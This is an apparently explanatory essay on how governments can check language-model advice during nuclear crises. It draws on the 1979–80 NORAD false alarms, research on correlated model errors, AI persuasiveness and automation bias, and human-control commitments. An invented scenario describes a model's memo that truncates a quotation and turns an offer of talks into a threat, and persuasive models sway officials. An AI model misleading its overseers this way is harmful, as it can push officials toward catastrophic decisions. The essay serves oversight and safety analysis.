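Six countries signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) states the declaration remains open to new endorsements, and the Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

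*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Russia is not on the published lists either. Two allied nuclear-armed states, France and Britain, are among the signatories, but the declaration gives no channel to Washington, Moscow or Beijing, where a misread alert would be most dangerous. It may still be useful for faults in commercial models, since several large developers have signed.

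### Do such rules cost too much time?

Officials may object that a government under threat has no time to match quotations or consult a list. A procedure that works in calm periods could delay a real warning.

The record of June 1980 is evidence against part of this objection. On 3 June, SAC alerted its crews in less than two minutes but needed half an hour to end the alert. Looking at the sensor readings would have taken seconds, because they were on the same boards as the false numbers. On 6 June, when an open telephone line connected the command posts, the Pentagon's conference lasted two minutes, so the precautions of that week did not slow officers down.

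Rules that officials settle beforehand can even save time, because a duty officer with a list does not have to debate who may recall the crews. Hart and Goldwater called such procedures "mandatory" for a real attack. Staff separate the exercise copy long before a crisis, a program can match quotations in seconds, and a notice to another government goes out after forces have moved.

The reply is less convincing for the slowest check, reading the source reports to find what a summary has left out. This may take hours for a long memo, and whether officials have that long depends on where the deadline comes from. If it comes from a satellite warning of missiles in flight, officers should check the radars and leave the memo unread. If the only deadline is the model's own forecast of an attack within 48 hours, an hour of reading takes only about 2% of that time.

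## Independent confirmation, conferences and human judgement applied to language-model advice

In 1979 and 1980 American officers rejected false warnings of attack because they looked at the sensor data, compared their screens by telephone and were willing to doubt what a computer displayed. These safeguards worked because somebody had information that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Officials who receive a language model's advice can similarly ask a second model, hold a meeting or rely on their own judgement, but these steps may not provide any independent information.

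### Asking a second model

A government that distrusts one model's memo might give the same reports to another company's model. If c is the chance of a shared error and q is the chance of a separate error in each model, the chance that both are wrong is c + (1 − c)q², the same formula as for two warning channels. Models may share an error because their developers used similar training data or methods, or because staff gave both models the same misleading document.

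*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were wrong on the same cases. The models judged which of two chatbot answers was better in 400 cases with a trusted label. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time. That is 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

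These figures imply an error rate of about 8.3% for each model, with c at about 5% and q at about 3%.

| | If errors were independent | With the measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The first model is wrong | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Both models are wrong | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| An answer on which both agree is wrong | 0.8% | 5.7% |

Agreement from a second one of these models cuts the risk of error by about a third, compared with about 90% if the second model were independent. Even if developers removed every error that arises separately in each model, both models would still be wrong in about 5% of cases.

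A third model adds little because the models' errors are correlated. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, n models provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56, so their three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a typical model alone.

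Disagreement between the models is more useful than agreement. In this example, they disagree in about 6% of cases, and the first model is wrong in half of those. A person who read the original reports whenever the models disagreed could catch about a third of the first model's errors. A second model is therefore useful for flagging cases to check, but officials should not treat its agreement as confirmation.

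### Shared mistakes on other tasks

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is very different from judging a foreign government's intentions, so the exact figures may not apply to such judgements. The overlap, however, appears in many kinds of task.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, checking one against another may therefore become less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

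The overlap was higher still on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models judging how sentences related to each other were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

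Asking one model repeatedly helps least. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.91 between runs of the same model and at 0.59 between different models. By the formula above, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models to about 1.7.

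Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. All three overestimated the chance of events happening, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A model with the same tendency would produce false alarms if officials asked it whether another country was about to attack.

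The models' forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.77, but this probably overstates their shared flaws because Spiro measured each error against what eventually happened. Two forecasters who both correctly gave a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have identical errors on every toss without sharing any flaw. These models are also older than the ones Hossain and colleagues tested.

### Choosing a less similar model

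A second model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the first. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checking model from another family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the model it checked. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the two models.

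Mixing strong and weak models gives more independence. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, freely downloadable models, but the smaller models made many more mistakes. Adding five of them to six leading models doubled the amount of independent information, yet the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the group of three.

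It may be better to measure how similar the models' writing is. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models. They then tested how much a compression program could shrink two models' answers when it compressed them together, since more shared patterns mean a smaller file. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they compared the result with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests.

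The most dissimilar pairs of models had about half as many shared failures, beyond what chance would produce, as the most similar pairs. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict shared failures this way. So two models may reach different conclusions on ordinary questions and still fail together on a hard one. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more accurate.

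*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that many leading models made highly correlated predictions of world events, but that the best combinations of forecasts came from models that were both accurate and dissimilar. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts differed more from the others. A government that wants a second model should therefore test pairs of models on past cases similar to its own, rather than choose by brand.

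### Evidence from outside the model

Even two completely different models would share an error if they read the same false report. The experiments above gave every model the same question, so they measured shared errors of knowledge and reasoning but not errors in the evidence. NORAD could check its computers against direct satellite and radar data, but a second model that reads the same documents as the first is more like a second computer with the same input.

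In the invented memo about Norland, the model cut the foreign minister's sentence short and so turned an offer of talks into a threat. If the transcript itself had ended too early, every model could have read it correctly and still mistaken Norland's offer for a threat.

| Second check | Could it expose a quotation that the model cut short? | Could it expose a transcript that was already cut short? |
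|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Possibly | No |
| Another company's model with the same transcript | Possibly | No |
| An analyst who reads the transcript | Yes | Only if the ending looks odd |
| A recording of the speech | Yes | Yes |
| Intercepted orders to Norland's missile crews | No, but they might show that the launchers are on exercise | No, but they might show that the launchers are on exercise |

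The recording and the intercepted orders come closest to dual phenomenology, because a different method produced them. They can still be wrong for the same reason if Norland is deceiving its observers. Staff should also trace where each report came from, since two agencies may have relied on the same informant.

An analyst's judgement is most independent if the analyst writes it down before seeing the model's. Someone who has read that an attack is likely may look for signs of one. An analyst who uses the same model to draft a report also loses much of that independence, even if the analyst signs it.

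### A meeting at which everyone has read the same memo

Comparing screens helped officers in June 1980 because the screens showed different false attacks. It did not help in November 1979, when they all showed the same one. A meeting of officials who have all read one model's memo resembles the 1979 case, because ten people may agree that Norland is about to attack on the basis of a single assessment.

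The loss is greatest when the model's summary replaces reports that the participants used to read themselves. With the full reports, the defence ministry's analyst might have noticed the troop movements, and the diplomat might have noticed the offer of talks. If both read only the same summary, neither can point out what it left out.

If every official asks the model separately, its answers may differ. Differing answers would be a useful warning that the advice is unreliable, much as the mismatched screens were in 1980. But they would not show which answer was right, and matching answers would be weak evidence that the advice was right, given the 0.91 correlation between runs of one model.

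Experiments with groups of language models support giving participants different material. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes one experiment in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model. In another, giving each participant its own share of the evidence kept participants from simply following one another and led to more substantial revisions. Because the participants were language models, these results are only suggestive for meetings of officials.

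A conference on the Norland memo could apply the same idea. One participant would read the full transcript, another would study the satellite photographs and last year's exercise reports, and a third would read the memo. The first two would give their views before hearing the model's conclusion. This would take longer than reading one summary aloud, but there is time for it when the forecast is of an attack within 48 hours.

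Senators Hart and Goldwater advised separating the assessment of an attack from the response to it, because they thought the two tasks involve different considerations at a time of great tension. Nobody they asked disagreed, though they found little or no formal study of the question. The Norland memo both predicted an attack and recommended action. The senators' advice suggests limiting a model to summarising the evidence, so that the officials who consider the options have to decide for themselves whether the threat is real.

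### Doubting a number and doubting an argument

The missile counts of June 1980 were easy to doubt because they made no sense. A well-argued memo from a language model is harder for an official to doubt, because it contains reasons, many of them true, and the model can answer an objection with more reasons within seconds.

Language models can be very persuasive in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text conversation. The persuader was an AI model or a person, and the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and the models by about 13.

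In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, talking to a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

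Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of that persuader's claims were inaccurate. Officials may do better on subjects they know, but probably not by much. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

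These results are only indirect evidence about crisis advice. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. A model that summarises reports has no such instruction, although a confident summary may still persuade. Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that would not help an official who has to decide within hours.

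The experiment with shorter replies suggests that staff could limit a memo to a dozen claims, each with its source, so that an official has time to check the important ones. The model would still be persuasive, since it matched the coached debaters even when its replies were shorter.

### Experiments with military advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also tested automation bias, in a task closer to national security. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

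People with intermediate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while those who know more understand its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make officials trust a model more without making them better at catching its mistakes.

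Military training may help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. The public hardly responded to the description of the testing.

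Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately. But the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used language models.

Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the easier trials, where they could have found the right answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide. This task is more like checking a missile count than assessing a memo. An official reading a forecast of Norland's intentions has no such guide, so the rate of following wrong advice could be much higher. Senior officials may also differ from cadets, since they have more experience but less time to check details.

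### When the machine is right

People can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

A language model might also detect things that tired officers miss. People detect fewer targets the longer they keep watch, but a model can compare a new report with thousands of old ones as easily at any hour. It could have flagged that Norland moves its launchers every autumn, or that a missile count did not fit the sensor data.

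The survey of forecasting research cites an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, but the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

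This argument is strongest when a person can check the doubt the model raises. If the model flags different dates in two documents, an analyst can open both and rule out a mistaken objection in a few minutes. The model's independence matters much less here, because the analyst can settle the question from the documents. However, a model's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none, and officials might become less careful if they expected it to catch every inconsistency.

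A model's objection could also be harmful if it persuaded officers to ignore a real attack. The limits on what an unconfirmed memo may set off should therefore also cover what it may stop, and a model's opinion alone should not cancel an alert that satellites and radars support.

### A person in the loop

Many governments and experts want to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part before a system can act. Podvig argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that this guarantees very little. In June 1980, people were involved at every stage, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers that the sensor data contradicted. The AI assessment that Podvig imagines on Strategic Air Command's screen might be even harder to set aside.

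Officers soon recognised that the display was wrong, but the procedure continued. SAC alerted its crews again on 6 June because its instructions had not changed.

A person in the loop is therefore useful only if the rules let that person stop the next step when in doubt. For example, an officer who distrusts a model's memo needs the authority to hold it back.

Podvig also argues that the technology may matter less than the assumptions behind it. If planners assume that the enemy could attack at any minute, that assumption will shape both the checklists and the officers' supposedly sound judgement. Assumptions in a language model's instructions can have the same effect. If staff tell the model that Norland is hostile and likely to strike first, every memo may reflect that belief, and an official who shares it will find the memos convincing. Staff could test for this by giving the model the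 same reports with a neutral description of Norland and comparing the results.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control over nuclear use, but such promises differ in whether they cover advice.

| Commitment | Countries | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Yes, for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision |
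| Joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States, Britain and France | Yes, in similar words |
| Statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | United States and China | No. It concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by October 2024 | Yes, but without singling out nuclear weapons |

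The word "informing" can cover warning data and intelligence summaries as well as the launch order. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and a government could argue that a routine summary is not critical. The statement by Biden and Xi is narrower, because a leader could comply with it by personally ordering a launch after reading only a model's memo.

In 2023 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, went further. Podvig quotes him as saying that AI "should not be in the loop or making the decisions" about nuclear use. Taken literally, this would exclude AI from the advice too. A government would find that hard to carry out, because staff may have used a language model on a report long before it reaches anyone who deals with nuclear weapons.

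The Political Declaration deals most directly with the person who reads the advice. Kahn and colleagues quote it as saying that countries should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration does not specify what training would be enough.

None of these commitments is a treaty or provides for inspections. They have no expiry date, but a later administration can replace the American review, which was the Biden administration's policy.

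An officer who forwards a language model's memo without checking it would still satisfy a commitment to keep a human in the loop. To protect against bad advice, the commitment would have to specify what that person does. It could, for example, require a named analyst to read the original evidence and record a separate judgement before the memo reaches the head of government. Other governments could not easily verify that this had happened, but domestic investigators could check the records afterwards.
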